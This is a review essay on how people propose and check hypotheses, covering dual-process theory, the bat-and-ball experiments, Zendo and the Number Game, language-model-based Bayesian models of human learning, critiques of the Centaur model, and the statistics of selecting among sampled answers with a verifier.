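Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick doubt that most correct answers to the bat-and-ball puzzle are intuitive. According to CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*, Meyer argues that people in the earlier work solved several variants, and many of their "intuitive" solutions came late in the series, when they may have been quickly applying a method they had learned. Nick Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* reports that the share of correct answers given without reflection, judged from what people said while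 thinking aloud, ranges from about 20% to 80% across puzzles, with the bat and ball at the high end. Byrd adds that it remains open whether these people solved the equation or used a shortcut.

What people do after a wrong first answer matters more for the two-stage account. Meyer and Frederick (2023) reported 59 studies with 72,310 people, in which they tried many ways to get people to check their answers. They used a problem in which a bat and a ball cost $110 together and the bat costs $100 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is $10, and the right one is $5. When they asked people to consider whether the answer could be $5, most still answered $10. When they gave people the answer and told them to type the number 5, 23% still got it wrong.

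Some of these people were probably not reading. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) suggests repeating the study with payment for correct answers, in case some were joking, though its author doubts that joking explains the result. Whatever the cause, failing to copy a 5 into a box is poor evidence about reasoning.

In a more informative experiment, Meyer and Frederick told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10, and asked whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone said yes. A second group first tried to solve the puzzle themselves, and most arrived at the same two prices. Three-quarters of those who did then said that $100 and $10 differ by $100. They can't all be unusually bad at subtraction, since they came from the majority of their group. People were much more likely to get the subtraction wrong when they had produced the prices themselves.

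Ellis's evaluator would score the two cases identically. Kahneman attributed errors on this puzzle to people skipping the check, but these people did check, and the answer they already held distorted the result. Evans's theory allows for this because it describes people as looking for reasons to keep the possibility they have in mind. Meyer and Frederick write that System 1 often seems to "override or corrupt" System 2. The only reliable way they found to prevent the error was to change the question so that the easy subtraction no longer gave a plausible answer, which alters the proposal but not the check.

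Time pressure greatly reduced the share of people who solved the puzzle, but encouraging people to take longer hardly raised it. Many of those who succeed therefore need slow thinking, while those who fail gain little from more of it.

### Hypotheses built from examples

Slow thinking can also produce candidate hypotheses, as when Klahr and Dunbar's participants listed possible rules for the toy vehicle. The two-stage account needs to explain how people find such hypotheses and whether they ignore the data until the checking stage.

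In *Grounding Compositional Hypothesis Generation in Specific Instances*, Bramley, Rothe and colleagues compared two answers using a version of Zendo, a hidden-rule game played with arrangements of coloured cones. Thirty people saw one arrangement that followed the rule, built and tested seven of their own, and then judged which of eight new ones followed it. They did this for ten rules, such as "there's a red", "nothing is upright" and "a blue touches a red".

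The first model draws rules from an abstract prior and then tests them. It starts with an empty statement and fills it in at random from a grammar of logical pieces, such as "all", "at least two", "red" and "larger than". Simple rules come up more often because they need fewer choices. About 20% of the generated rules are true of every arrangement, for example "all cones are red or not red", and another 15% are self-contradictory. Many others conflict with what the learner has already seen.

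The second model starts from an arrangement that followed the rule. Suppose it contains two large red cones and a small blue one. The learner then does the following:

1. Notice a cone or a pair of cones, and one feature, such as the colour of a red cone.
2. Turn this into a statement about cones in general, such as "is red".
3. Perhaps add to it, as in "is red and large".
4. Count how many cones fit, and choose a true way of saying so, such as "there is a large red cone" or "exactly two cones are large and red".

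Every rule built from an example is true of the arrangement that prompted it. Bramley and colleagues drew 10,000 rules from each model and discarded those that conflicted with any of a participant's eight observations. On average, 610 of the rules built from examples survived, compared with 352 of those drawn from the abstract prior. The advantage matters most to a learner who can handle only a few hypotheses. With 1, 10 or 100 initial rules, the example-based model predicted the new arrangements more accurately. With 10,000, the abstract model was slightly more accurate, at 72% correct against 70%.

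The example-based model also described people's choices better overall. It fit ten of the 30 participants best, while the abstract model fit only three best. A model that chose at random fit the other 17 best, so we can learn little from this result about more than half of the participants. People got 66% of the new arrangements right, and even the example-based model predicted their choices only loosely. Bramley and colleagues concluded that people generate hypotheses in a "partly instance driven way", which is about as much as a study of 30 people supports.

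If they are right, part of the checking happens during the proposing, because the learner never considers a rule that the example rules out. Since the generator has already used the example, the learner also has to divide each rule's weight by q, the probability of proposing it, as in importance sampling. Bramley and colleagues gave all the surviving rules equal weight, so the kinds of rule that examples readily suggest count for more than Bayesian inference allows. People may make the same mistake. Jan-Philipp Fränken and colleagues later found that people's new guesses keep features of their old ones, which also suggests that proposing and checking overlap, since people build new proposals from old guesses that have survived some checking.

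### How earlier judgements shape later proposals

Over time, checking can change the process that proposes hypotheses. In amortised inference, a learner who has worked hard on one problem can reuse the result on later ones, spreading the effort across them. The name comes from accounting, where a firm spreads the cost of a purchase over the years in which it uses it.

In the running example from the Number Game, "powers of two" comes to mind 5% of the time, and a learner needs 90 draws to bring the risk of missing it below 1%. If the concept often turns out to be right over many games and starts coming to mind 30% of the time, 13 draws are enough. The evaluator has not changed, but its earlier evaluations have improved the proposals, so it has fewer to check.

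Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2018) tested for such reuse in *Remembrance of Inferences Past*. They used the task in which people estimate which objects a scene contains, and asked two questions in a row. The wording of the first question affected answers to the second only when the two were related, and in those cases some of the error from a misleading first question carried over. A further experiment with a memory task suggested that people reuse a summary of their earlier answer and do not store every possibility they considered.

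*A Theory of Learning to Infer* (Dasgupta and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to the old puzzle of why people give too little weight to the prior in some experiments, as with Tom W., and too little weight to the data in others. It proposes that people learn a quick method that goes straight from a problem to an answer, and that this method has limited capacity, so it becomes accurate on the problems they meet most.

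In the problem with two urns of red and white balls, someone who has only seen cases where both urns are equally likely at the start loses nothing by ignoring the prior. The quick method will learn to ignore it, and will then fail when one urn is much more likely. Someone whose problems had strong priors and uninformative samples will learn to rely on the prior and neglect the sample. Dasgupta and colleagues produced both errors in the laboratory by changing the mix of problems that people saw. This is good evidence that fast judgement depends on past problems, but the experimenter supplied the hypotheses, so it bears on fast weighing more than on how new rules come to mind.

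Training studies show that slow reasoning can quickly become fast. In *Debiasing System 1*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022) briefly explained to people the logic behind group-size problems and problems like the one about Linda. They then used the two-response method to test whether training had made people better at correcting themselves or had given them better intuitions. After training, most people's first, hurried answers were correct. This agrees with De Neys's view that answers that once took deliberation become intuitive with practice. It also suggests why Meyer and De Neys disagree about the bat and ball, since people who recently learned the trick and people who have known it for years may both answer at once.

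Amortisation does not by itself show that there is only one process, because a slow process could train a separate fast one to do the same task. But it does mean that we cannot sort thoughts into fast and slow by their content. One person may have to think slowly to weigh a group's small size against a vivid description, while another does it automatically.

### Objections to dual-process theory

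Some critics reject the division into two types of thinking altogether, and Evans and Stanovich answered several of them in 2013. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued that two-system theories are conceptually unclear and rest on questionable methods and too little evidence. They also doubted that the features usually assigned to each system occur together. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer shared this doubt. They argued that six either-or features, such as fast or slow and conscious or unconscious, can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but only two of those combinations would occur if there were really two systems.

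Evans and Stanovich called the demand that the features of each type of process always occur together a straw man, because their own definition rests mainly on working memory and does not require the other features to do so. They agreed that many theories are vague, but not that their own is.

David Melnikoff and John Bargh renewed the criticism in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018). They argued that being conscious, intentional, controllable and efficient are separate properties, and that researchers had assumed without testing that they occur together. An experienced driver, for example, changes gear on purpose but with almost no effort. The 2013 reply still applies to theories as narrow as Evans and Stanovich's, but it means researchers can no longer infer which type of process produced a response from the fact that it was fast or unconscious.

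Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued that intuition and deliberation are the same kind of process because both follow rules. Evans and Stanovich replied that any process a computer can model follows rules in some sense, so the fact that both follow rules doesn't show whether they rely on one mechanism or two.

The dispute is sharpest over belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. In experiments by Evans and colleagues in 1983, people accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, the figures were 71% and 10%. Both logic and belief clearly affected people's judgments. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer explained this as a conflict between two rules within a single process, and Evans and Stanovich conceded that the conflict alone shows only two influences, not two separate processes.

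Evans and Stanovich argue for two processes mainly because logic affects people's answers less, and belief affects them more, when people have less time or a second task to do. If the task had simply become harder, people would make more random errors, and both logic and belief would matter less. Evans and Stanovich add that different brain areas are active when people answer by logic and when they answer by belief, and that people who score higher on intelligence tests resist belief bias better, at least when they are told to reason logically.

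This is fair evidence against a process that only gets noisier under pressure, but weaker evidence against a single process that considers things one at a time, in order. Dasgupta and colleagues' Markov chain is a single process, yet stopping it early increases the influence of its starting point. Similarly, if people consider believability before logical form, they will rely more on belief when hurried, without switching to a different kind of thinking.

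Rachel Stephens, John Dunn and Brett Hayes formally tested one-process and two-process models in *Are There Two Processes in Reasoning?* (2018), using experiments in which some people judge whether a conclusion necessarily follows and others judge whether it is plausible. In the simplest one-process model, every argument has a single strength, and people say yes when it passes a threshold, which is higher for "necessarily follows" than for "plausible". In a two-process model, people answer each question using a different kind of strength, so a change to an argument could make it seem more plausible but less valid.

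They compared the models on three sets of data and rejected almost all the testable ones, including every one with two kinds of strength. The only testable model to survive had one strength and two thresholds that could move independently. This is strong evidence against the common idea that people judge validity by slow thinking and plausibility by fast thinking, though it covers only one family of tasks. In those tasks people judge arguments that somebody else has written, so the results count against two kinds of evaluation but leave open whether proposing is a different process from evaluating. Most of the debate over dual-process theory also leaves this open, because its standard puzzles offer a choice of answers or cue an obvious one.

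### Two functions, two kinds of process or two systems

The weakest version of the claim, that proposing and checking are different functions a learner has to perform, is well supported. People recognise good hypotheses that they had failed to think of, and Morris, Phillips and colleagues found that different information governs which options come to mind and which ones people choose. The functions can overlap, as when a person builds a rule out of an example, and still be different.

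A stronger version holds that there are two kinds of process, one that needs working memory and one that does not. This distinction also has some support, from the effects of load and from differences between people. It does not line up with the two functions, because either kind of process can do either job:

| | Little use of working memory | Heavy use of working memory |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | "10 cents" comes to mind | Listing possible rules for the toy vehicle before experimenting |
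| Checking | Choosing the larger group within three seconds | Working out that $100 and $10 differ by $90 |

The natural reading of Ellis's model, with System 1 as the generator and System 2 as the evaluator, matches only two of the four cells. Piriyakulkij and colleagues instead treat the whole loop of proposing and re-weighing as slow thinking, which allows for a fast route that does both in one step. Their mapping fits the two-response results and amortisation better. Neither mapping covers people whose checking is biased towards the answer they have already given.

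The strongest version, that the mind contains two separate systems, has the least support. Evans and Stanovich themselves dropped the term "systems", and practice moves the same judgement from slow to fast, which would be odd if each system had its own kind of content. Kahneman used the two systems mainly to describe types of thinking, and Ellis's description of the 2023 model as a dual-process model does not require the mind to have separate systems. To describe people more closely, such a model would need a generator that learns from the evaluator's past outputs, and an evaluator that rates its own generator's proposals more leniently than another person's.

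## Language models as the proposer in models of human learning

In Ellis's 2023 model, a language model generates hypotheses, and ordinary computer code and Bayes' rule evaluate them. This makes the two-stage account precise enough to predict people's answers.

### How Ellis's model works

Many earlier Bayesian models of open-ended learning used program learning, in which the researcher designs a small programming language for a task, treats each short program as a possible concept and searches for programs that fit the examples. A language small enough to search tends to leave out concepts that people can learn, but adding enough to cover them all makes the search too slow. DreamCoder, a 2021 system by Ellis and others, reduces the problem by adding useful pieces to its language and training a neural network to guide the search.

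Ellis wrote the concepts in English instead. In the Number Game, the model works as follows:

1. Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on computer code, receives four sample concepts, such as "The number is a power of 3". It then sees the player's examples, say 16, 8, 2 and 64, and completes a sentence that begins "The number is". Repeating this produces up to 100 candidates.
2. Codex translates each candidate into a short function in the programming language Python.
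3. A computer runs the function on every number from 1 to 100 to find the concept's members.
4. The size of the concept gives the likelihood of the examples, with a small allowance for stray ones.
5. The model removes duplicates and weights each remaining concept by its prior times its likelihood.
6. To judge a new number, the model adds up the shares of the concepts that contain it.

Running code makes the check exact and settles ambiguities in the English, such as whether 1 counts as a power of two. Ellis did not consider the code essential and suggested that another neural network could compare concepts with data more loosely.

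Ellis tried two priors. The pretrained prior is the probability that a small open language model gives to the English sentence stating a concept. For the tuned prior, a pretrained network turns the sentence into 384 numbers, and the model takes the exponential of a weighted sum of them. A concept whose sum is one point higher than another's therefore has a prior about 2.7 times as high. Ellis adjusted the weights until the model's predictions came as close as possible to people's average judgements, which does not require asking anyone which rule they had in mind.

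### Results on the Number Game

The human data were ratings from Tenenbaum's eight players for eight sets of examples. With 50 to 100 proposals, the pretrained prior matched the average ratings fairly well, and the tuned prior matched them very closely.

Ellis then changed one part at a time. The match was poor when Codex proposed concepts without seeing the examples, and clearly worse when the model stored its concepts as Python code instead of English, even with a tuned prior. When Ellis replaced Codex with Llama 2, a probably weaker open model, the match was worse with few proposals but nearly recovered with more. Careful weighing can therefore largely make up for a weaker generator if it makes enough proposals.

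Ellis also tested the shortcut of removing duplicates instead of dividing by q. Codex, unlike GPT-4, provides the probability of each sentence it produces, so Ellis could run proper importance sampling on the number concepts. The shortcut matched people's judgments slightly better than importance sampling did. This supports the shortcut's predictions, but gives less support to the fitted prior.

GPT-4 on its own behaved very differently from the players. Ellis asked it ten times whether each test number belonged and used the share of yes answers. Ellis did not count the differences as mistakes, since there is no correct answer to whether 30 belongs with 60. DreamCoder also matched people less well, although it considered about 10,000 programs for each set of examples. Because it had found good programs for all eight sets, Ellis attributed the difference to how it represents concepts and sets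 its prior.

### Results on logical concepts

Ellis's second test used concepts with right answers. In an earlier experiment, 1,596 people had each tried to learn the meaning of an invented word such as "wudsy". They saw batches of one to five shapes, which varied in size, colour and form, and picked the ones they thought were wudsy. After each batch, they learned the right answer. The 112 concepts ranged from simple ones, such as "green triangle", to ones that depend on the other shapes in the batch, such as "the largest shape of its colour".

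GPT-4 proposed 100 new rules for each batch, and the learning model weighed them together with all earlier proposals. Older examples counted for less, to imitate forgetting. In one version of the formula, the tenth most recent example would count a tenth as much as the latest.

The model explained 81% of the variation in people's answers (R² = 0.81), far more than GPT-4 alone. Its accuracy was within 3% of people's. Without the tuned prior, it matched people's answers much less well, because the pretrained prior is very sensitive to wording and the same logical rule can be worded many ways in English. When Ellis tuned the model to maximize its accuracy, it did slightly better than people on the task but predicted their answers less well.

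The model also made some of the same mistakes as people. One concept required a shape to be blue and the largest in the batch, but both people and the model seem to have learned "the largest blue shape". If the largest shape in a batch is red, no shape fits the correct rule, but the largest blue one fits the mistaken rule.

The rival model learned programs by searching a logical language of 28 building blocks chosen for this experiment. It matched people slightly less well, despite searching for about 10⁹ steps by Ellis's estimate (five billion in the appendix). Its hypotheses also came partly from batches that people had not yet seen and from other learning sequences. Ellis therefore treats it as a theory of the ideal solution, not a description of steps a person could take.

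However, Ellis's model considers many hypotheses by the end. If it adds 100 for each batch, it has up to 1,500 distinct hypotheses after the fifteenth. This is far more than the couple of dozen that Ellis suggested each person might draw in the Number Game, and more than anyone could keep in mind at once.

Ellis also tested two new concepts, shapes of the most common colour and shapes of the least common colour, on 16 people. People learned the first after two batches, as the model predicted, and the second after three, one fewer than predicted. The competing logic-based model could not express either concept, because nobody had given it a way to count colours. This is the best evidence in the paper for stating hypotheses in English, though the sample was small and most of the participants came from Ellis's own academic department.

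### Adding experiments and revision

*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* extended Ellis's approach to Zendo, a game in which players choose what to test. It used sequential Monte Carlo to revise a small set of English rules after each result, with GPT-4 Turbo proposing the rules and their revisions.

To choose an experiment, the program asks the language model for arrangements that would support or refute each current rule, then builds the one it calculates is likely to change its beliefs most. If it holds four equally probable rules, an arrangement that fits only two will always eliminate half of them, while one that fits all four would teach it nothing if the answer is yes.

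This calculation mattered more than the language model's ideas for experiments. With the calculation, the program judged 6.55 of 8 test arrangements correctly on average. It averaged 5.84 with randomly built experiments and 4.72 when the language model chose an experiment without the calculation. The language model was good at proposing rules, but with ten candidate experiments to choose from, its proposals worked no better than those of a simple random generator of arrangements.

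People who played the same games in Bramley and colleagues' experiment averaged 5.26 out of 8, so the best program was too accurate to be a model of them. The researchers therefore tried fuzzy rules, which hold most of the time instead of always. For example, an arrangement that fits the rule might get a yes only 70% of the time. Fuzzy rules lowered the program's score to 5.35 and raised the share of variation in human accuracy that it accounted for, across rules and types of test arrangement, from 10% to 57%.

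The researchers also report the probability that each version of the program gave to people's actual answers. The last column below follows from these totals if they cover all 2,400 judgements (30 people each judging eight arrangements for each of ten rules).

| Version | Average score out of 8 | Log likelihood of people's answers | Typical probability given to each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing rules, revised after each result | 6.55 | −5,210 | 11% |
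| All-or-nothing rules, proposed in one batch | 6.01 | −2,921 | 30% |
| Fuzzy rules, proposed in one batch | 4.57 | −1,661 | 50% |
| Fuzzy rules, revised after each result | 5.35 | −1,479 | 54% |
| Bramley and colleagues' best model | – | −1,539 | 53% |
| Tossing a coin | 4 | −1,664 | 50% |

All-or-nothing rules predict people's answers worse than a coin flip because they can give almost no probability to an answer that breaks the favoured rule, and people often gave such answers. The fuzzy, revised version does best, but it predicts a single answer only slightly better than chance. It mainly succeeds at predicting which arrangements people found hard.

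Some people may have been guessing, since Bramley and colleagues found that a model choosing at random best described 17 of these 30 participants. The researchers argue that real regularities are seldom exact, so people may reasonably look for rules that only mostly hold. Guessing and a belief in exceptions would both produce noisy answers, and a fuzzy rule allows for either. Asking people whether their rule allowed exceptions would help to tell the two explanations apart.

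Bramley and colleagues' formal language for Zendo cannot express the rule "the majority of blocks is red". The researchers tested this rule on a new group of people, and both the people and the program learned it 30% to 40% of the time.

The program is a limited model of science because it cannot propose that an unseen object exists and because it changes its hypotheses one piece at a time. The researchers compare this to what the historian Thomas Kuhn called normal science, and do not claim to explain how someone rethinks a whole body of old evidence.

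### Learning algorithms from examples

Piriyakulkij and colleagues later applied the same method to harder rules. Their main test came from *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024), in which people tried to learn rules that turn one list of numbers into another. One rule turns 1, 3, 9, 7 into 1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7. Nearly everyone learned it within three examples. Another rule outputs the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers. About half the participants never learned it.

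Rule and colleagues built a program-learning model with operations that rewrite programs as well as operations on lists. For example, it can start by memorising the examples and then merge two similar memorised lines into a general rule. This lets the data guide the search. On 100 rules, their model fitted people better than earlier ones and searched far less. They calculated that the amount of search needed to match the median person was consistent with how long people think.

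Piriyakulkij and colleagues used 250 such rules, 100 easier and 150 harder. Their model made only five proposals at a time, but it predicted which rules people would find easy or difficult far better than the symbolic search did with up to 500,000 programs for each new example. On the 100 easier rules, they also compared learning curves, and their model came closest to people's on 70. The symbolic search and a version of their model that processed all the examples at once split the other 30 about equally.

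The figures 5 and 500,000 are a fair comparison of how many hypotheses each model considers, but not of how much computing each one does. A single proposal from GPT-4 takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. It also draws on training with huge amounts of text and code, where repeating, reversing and filtering lists are common exercises, so much of the search took place during training. People have prior experience too, so this is not an objection to the model as a psychological theory, but needing only five proposals should not count as evidence that the problem is easy.

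To model order effects in the Number Game, Thaker and colleagues used 130 particles, or 70 to imitate a distracted player. The new model fitted better with 70 and 20, respectively. Distraction made almost no difference when the misleading 31 came early in the sequence, so the evidence for using fewer particles to imitate distraction comes mainly from the other order.

In Zendo, the program's match with people first improved and then declined as the researchers allowed more calls to the language model. They take this as support for bounded rationality, since people seem to behave like a learner with a moderate budget. One would expect the decline if people have limits, but fuzzy rules also lower the program's score towards the human level. Either less search or more noise can produce a mediocre score, so the shape of the curve does not identify which limit people have.

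### From a good fit to a shared mechanism

A model can predict people's answers well without working the way they do. Oude Maatman, in *Psychology’s Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it*, argues that the data in psychology are consistent with many rival theories, and that writing a theory in mathematical form does not change this. Ellis and the later researchers offer their models as descriptions of the steps people take, so they need evidence beyond a good fit to people's answers.

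Part of the fit may come from the generator's training. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so their proposals already favour ideas people find natural. Their training text may even include descriptions of the tasks, since textbooks describe the Number Game. A theory that uses such a generator therefore builds in some of the human behaviour it is meant to explain. It also doesn't explain how a child, who has read none of this text, comes to think of good hypotheses.

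Ellis replied that the theory needs only a generator that is random and unreliable but right often enough that it doesn't need millions of attempts. A language model is a reasonable stand-in for that, even if the human process works very differently. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also note that language models on their own did not behave like people in these tasks. This is good evidence that the human-written text the models were trained on does not fully explain the match with people. It shows that adding an evaluator makes a language model more human-like, but not that people have a separate evaluator.

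The choice of language model also affects how to interpret the number of hypotheses. Piriyakulkij and colleagues mainly used GPT-4 and avoided models trained to reason at length, partly because such training rewards a single best answer instead of many plausible ones. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026), which compares a similar particle model with children, found that the newer GPT-5.2 could complete the task with a single particle. If a stronger generator needs fewer hypotheses, then 20 particles for a distracted player is a setting that works with GPT-4 rather than a measure of how many ideas a distracted person can hold.

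The models also predict averages across people (about 20 per concept in the logical test), which don't show how many rules each person had in mind. Ellis suggested that a population may be harder to model than an individual and may need more samples, which is a reason to expect a smaller number for one person. To find that number, researchers would have to fit the model to each person's sequence of answers, as Bonawitz and colleagues did with children's guesses about blocks.

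Researchers who build these models have many choices. Ellis's model has about 400 fitted parameters, nearly all of them in the tuned prior. In the Number Game, eight sets with about 30 test numbers each would give only about 240 average ratings, so there were probably more parameters than data points. Ellis guarded against overfitting by testing each prediction on ratings not used in fitting, but the prior could still be fitted to other ratings for the same set of examples.

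The logical test has a similar weakness. Two groups of people had learned each concept from different examples, and Ellis fitted the model to one group and tested it on the other. The result of 0.81 shows that the model generalises to new people and new examples, but the test did not cover new concepts. The prior had 384 adjustable weights for 112 concepts, so it could have learned how hard each concept was. Only the two colour concepts tested the model on concepts it had not been fitted to.

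Later versions have fewer fitted parameters but still involve choices. Piriyakulkij and colleagues favour short rules in every task, but by different amounts. In Zendo, a ten-word rule has a quarter of the prior of a five-word rule (half in the 2024 paper), while in the Number Game it has less than 1%. Their settings for fuzzy rules also assume that a rule is more reliable when it predicts no (about 90%) than when it predicts yes (about 70%). One human pattern they reproduce is that people judge arrangements that break the rule more accurately than ones that follow it. These settings alone would produce that pattern in a program that found the right rule. They can't explain every case, since in the 2024 data the easier type of arrangement varied with the rule, and the fuzzy, revised version predicted which type was easier almost every time.

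Ellis acknowledged that it is unclear how much of the success comes from the general theory and how much from engineering decisions. Ellis replied that language models and prompts add freedom, but they remove the need to design a special language for each task, which is a large source of freedom in program learning. Ellis was "cautiously optimistic" that the approach would need less adjustment for each new task, because default networks had worked well. In support of this, using one prompt for all the logical concepts instead of two lowered R² only from 0.81 to 0.80. In Zendo, the 2024 program also predicted people's answers better than Bramley and colleagues' model, even though their model's parameters were fitted to those answers and the program's were not.

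Because these models write their hypotheses in English, they can be wrong about people's rules as well as their answers, unlike a pure predictor. Ellis used these written hypotheses to explain particular mistakes, such as "the largest blue shape". Researchers could also ask players to write down their rule after each batch, then check whether the model's leading rules match. Agreement on the rules would be much stronger evidence for a shared mechanism than agreement on the answers.

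### Models without explicit hypotheses

Meta-learned networks predict people's answers in a single step, without listing any hypotheses. The one that Lake, Jagadish and Jiang trained on the Number Game matched people better than the Bayesian model did. That comparison used answers from Bigelow and Piantadosi's 606 online participants, a far larger group than Ellis's eight raters, so the two results do not show whether the network or Ellis's model is the better account.

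The network first learned by imitating the Bayesian model, so its training examples reflected the theory's criteria for a good concept. In a reply to commentaries on meta-learned models of cognition, Marcel Binz, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues organised the discussion around the tension between a network's data and its architecture. If most of the human-like behaviour comes from the data, a theory of where such data come from is still needed. Piriyakulkij and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, because their own model can spend more time on a difficult problem and output its hypotheses without training a new network.

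*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 trained further to predict people's responses in psychology experiments. The training data covers 160 experiments, written out as text, with about 60,000 participants and more than ten million choices. The further training added only 0.15% to the model's parameters.

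For people whose data was held back from training, Centaur gave the choices they actually made a typical probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for the unmodified Llama. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices in some experiments it had never seen, including one on logical reasoning.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, object that predicting a person's next choice from their past choices is much easier than behaving like a person. Suppose someone chooses option A for 53 rounds and then, after the rewards change, option B for 47. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right 98 times out of 99, but if it plays the game using its own past choices, it never switches.

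Centaur was also run by itself, with its own choices fed back to it. In a task where the better option changes halfway, it adapted more weakly than the unmodified Llama, and in some runs it never adapted. Another test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Centaur had not trained on. In it, people work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and must notice when the rule changes. This is a small case of holding a hypothesis and dropping it when the evidence turns against it. A specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did, and Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to the old rule and by failing to stay with the new one.

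Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur by itself, and on a task where people explore two options, its average reward was close to theirs (54.1 against 52.8). Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on the same task and found that it did not reproduce the main effect, that people explore more when they have more choices left, so a model can earn a similar reward while choosing differently.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses its instructions. They took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and replaced the instructions with an order to always press J. A model that understood the order would have pressed J every time and so predicted people's responses badly, but Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When they removed everything but the sequence of key presses, it still beat them on two. Centaur did best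 with the original text, so it uses some of the context, but patterns in the key presses evidently explain part of its success.

The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. In a news report, O'Grady (2025) describes it recalling too many digits and responding at superhuman speed. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that these differences arise because the model has none of the basic limits of human thought, and that even a perfect imitation would not explain anything. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls the approach a path to "a unified model of behavior sans cognition" and notes that Binz and colleagues had softened their claim to a unified model by publication.

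The last objection applies to Centaur but not to Ellis's model. Bounded rationality is a theory about limits, and researchers cannot use a model that recalls more digits than any person to learn which limits people have. They can change the explicit limit in Ellis's model and check whether people under pressure change in the same way. However, Ellis's model has weaker predictive evidence, since nobody has tested it on anything like 160 experiments.

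Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a finished theory as the next step, and give an example of how it could help. In one experiment, people chose between two products using four expert ratings. A language model suggested that people count the positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This strategy fitted their choices better than earlier theories did, but much worse than Centaur did.

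The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the suggested rule missed. In all of them, people had preferred a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a mixture of the two strategies. The mixture fitted as well as Centaur did, and people can understand it. Researchers could use the same method on the Number Game by looking for answers that Lake and colleagues' network predicts and Ellis's model misses.

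## How well the account fits AI systems that sample and select

Ellis and the later researchers used a language model as part of a theory of human learning. Engineers combine similar parts to get more correct answers from a language model. Their systems differ in what proposes the candidates, what weighs them, and how separate the two jobs are.

| System | What proposes | What weighs | Are the two separate? |
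|---|---|---|---|
| Many sampled answers, one selected | A language model, run many times | A vote, a test or another model | Yes |
| Training by reward (reinforcement learning) | The model in training | The reward | Yes during training, but no evaluator remains afterwards |
| A reasoning model | The model, as it writes | The same model, as it writes on | No |

### Sampling many answers and selecting one

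The simplest system samples several answers to a problem and hands in one of them. If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n samples is right is the coverage:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The formula assumes a single value of p, but problems differ in difficulty. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, solves a problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten samples would include at least one correct answer for 96% of them. Calculating from each problem's own success rate gives only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding samples from a second model, Gemma-7B, would help only to a limited extent, because the two models' success rates on the same problems correlate at 0.80.

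Coverage measures only the generator. With enough samples, coverage on MATH reached 98%, but majority voting, which returns the most frequent answer, stayed near 43%. Voting has no separate evaluator. It weights each answer by how often the generator produces it, which is correct only if the generator already proposes answers in proportion to their posterior probabilities. If the generator's most likely answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to return it.

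Suppose instead that a checker, such as a set of tests for a computer program, accepts or rejects each candidate, and the system hands in one accepted candidate at random. The checker accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Iyengar's formula for the chance of handing in a right answer is:

success = (t × p ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ), where s = t × p + f × (1 − p)

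Here s is the chance that the checker accepts any one sample. The first bracket is the share of accepted answers that are right, which doesn't depend on n. The second bracket is the chance that the checker accepts at least one sample, which approaches 1 as n grows. The table assumes that 5% of samples are right and that the checker accepts 90% of right answers.

| Samples | Coverage | Success if the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers | Success if it accepts 1% of wrong answers |
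|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% | 78% |
| 100 | 99% | 32% | 82% |

*Odds Law* (2026) derives the limit from Bayes' rule, with the checker's verdict as the evidence and t and f as its likelihoods. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t ÷ f. The odds start at 1 to 19, so a checker with t ÷ f = 9 raises them to 9 to 19, a probability of 32%.

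A second, independent check would multiply the odds by 9 again and bring the share to 81%. But checks of the same answer are rarely independent. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of MATH problems passed at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of several judgements lowered the best success rate the system could reach on those problems, but not on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

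Other selectors give every candidate a score and return the highest. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that more samples can then do harm. Suppose the scores of right answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while those of wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A right answer usually beats a wrong one, so a few samples help. In a large sample, however, the highest score usually belongs to a wrong answer, because the scores of wrong answers vary more. Yano and colleagues estimate where the best wrong answer catches up:

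n ≈ exp((difference between the means)² ÷ (2 × (difference between the standard deviations)²))

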